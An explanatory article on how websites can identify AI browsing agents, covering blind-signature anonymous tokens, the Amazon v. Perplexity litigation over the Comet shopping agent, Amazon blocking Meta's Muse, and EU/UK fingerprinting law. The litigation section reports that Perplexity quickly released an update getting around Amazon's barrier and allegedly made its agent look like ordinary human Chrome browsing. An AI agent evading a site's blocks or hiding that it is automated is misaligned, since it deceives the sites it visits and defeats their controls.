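Anonymous credentials let a visitor prove a fact, such as having an approved device, without revealing who they are. Apple introduced one kind, Private Access Tokens, in 2022 so that people would have fewer CAPTCHAs to solve. When a site asks for a token, Apple checks the device and the user's Apple account. A separate company, the issuer, then signs a token, which the device passes to the site. Apple does not learn which site asked, and the site learns only that some device passed the check.

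The method relies on a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a value without seeing it. In simplified form, the device turns a random token into a number h and chooses a secret random number r. The issuer's public key consists of the numbers N and e, and its private key is d. All the calculations are modulo N, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by N. The device sends the issuer

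b = h × rᵉ.

The issuer signs b by calculating bᵈ, which equals hᵈ × r. The device divides by r to get the signature s = hᵈ, and the site checks that sᵉ = h. Because r disguised h, the issuer cannot match the finished token to the request it signed, even if it compares records with the site.

This kind of token does not prove that a person is in control, since a local agent may be running on an approved device. For agents, a more useful credential might prove that a visitor is acting for a paying customer and has not exceeded a daily limit. Developers are working on anonymous credentials that enforce such limits. However, a site can't recognise a troublemaker who returns with one, so it has to rely on limits to control some of the abuse it now stops by blocking.

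These systems also depend on issuers, and each site has to choose which ones to trust. People whose devices aren't supported by a trusted issuer may face more puzzles or lose access. A dishonest issuer could make tokens traceable by signing each person's with a different key, so outsiders need a way to check that everyone gets the same key. The issuer's name can also help identify a visitor if few others use that issuer.

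### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A US court case has tested whether a local agent has to declare itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account, and Amazon objected to it. According to the complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got around it.

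Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of covertly entering customer accounts and disguising automated activity as human browsing (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of using its dominance to stifle competition. It also argued that Amazon wanted to suppress a product that threatened its advertising and upselling, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026).

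Much of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity concerned the User-Agent header. Perplexity could have used it to show when the assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block the assistant, but chose not to. The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of making its agent look like an ordinary Chrome user. A Chrome-like header is weak evidence of disguise by itself, because many agents run in browsers built on the same code as Chrome and need pages to treat them like Chrome.

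On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken federal and Californian computer-crime laws. She ordered it to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith explained why in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

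The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to someone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Amazon argued that Perplexity did this because its servers directed an assistant that acted autonomously. The judges disagreed. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages directly from Amazon, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and concluded that the user was accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable. The Californian claim failed for the same reason.

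Civil liberties groups had raised the related concern that Amazon's interpretation would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools (Knight Institute, *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*, 2026).

In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the judges ruled only on a temporary order, under two laws and on the facts presented so far. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the ruling in concluding that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. The judges left Amazon free to set terms of service for its users and did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Their reasoning may not protect cloud agents, because a cloud agent's provider connects to the site from its own machines.

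Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from its own servers (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The lower court had not yet decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

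Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. It complained that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Constantin notes that both of Amazon's moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves but also wants the right to refuse them, so a provider that expects to be refused has little reason to identify its agent.

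### Fingerprinting under EU and UK law

In the EU, the rule behind cookie banners also covers most fingerprinting. Under Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive, anyone who reads information from a user's device needs the user's consent, unless the access is solely to transmit a communication or is strictly necessary for an online service the user has requested. European data protection authorities applied the rule to fingerprinting in 2014 and confirmed a broad reading of it in 2024. Anyone who fingerprints people for advertising therefore needs their consent.

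The directive has no separate exception for security. A bank could argue that it needs a fingerprint to protect a login the customer has requested, but a site that fingerprints every reader to look for bots has a weaker case. Using the same readings for advertising would require consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies when a fingerprint relates to an identifiable person. Under the GDPR, fraud prevention counts as a legitimate interest, but that does not remove the need for consent under the directive. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an explicit exception for security.

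The UK has similar consent rules, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is clearer about security, listing preventing or detecting fraud among the purposes that can count as strictly necessary for a requested service. The Act also extends the rules to information that a device sends automatically and raises the maximum fine to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Neither system was designed for agents. The consent rules presumably protect a local agent's user like any other user, because the site is reading that person's device. A cloud agent's fingerprint describes the provider's machine, so it is less clear whether the rules apply. A signature that identifies only the provider should raise fewer privacy problems, since it reveals little about the user.

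### Matching the answer to the need

A site rarely needs answers to all four identification questions. The table gives the least revealing way to answer each one.

| Question | Who needs the answer | Least revealing way to give it | What remains disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the visitor an agent? | Sites that set rules for agents or count human visitors | A header showing that an agent is active, though anyone can fake or omit it | Whether an agent in the user's own browser has to declare itself |
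| Which product is it? | Sites that admit, limit or bill particular agents | A signature using one key for all the provider's customers | Whether a shop should be able to refuse an agent that competes with its own |
| Which model controls it? | The provider, and investigators after an incident | A private record kept by the provider | Who can demand the record, and how long the provider should keep it |
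| Which user or running copy is it? | Shops taking orders, and services that limit each person's use | A login used only on that site, or an anonymous token if the site only needs to enforce a limit | Who should issue tokens, and how to stop repeated abuse without linking visits |
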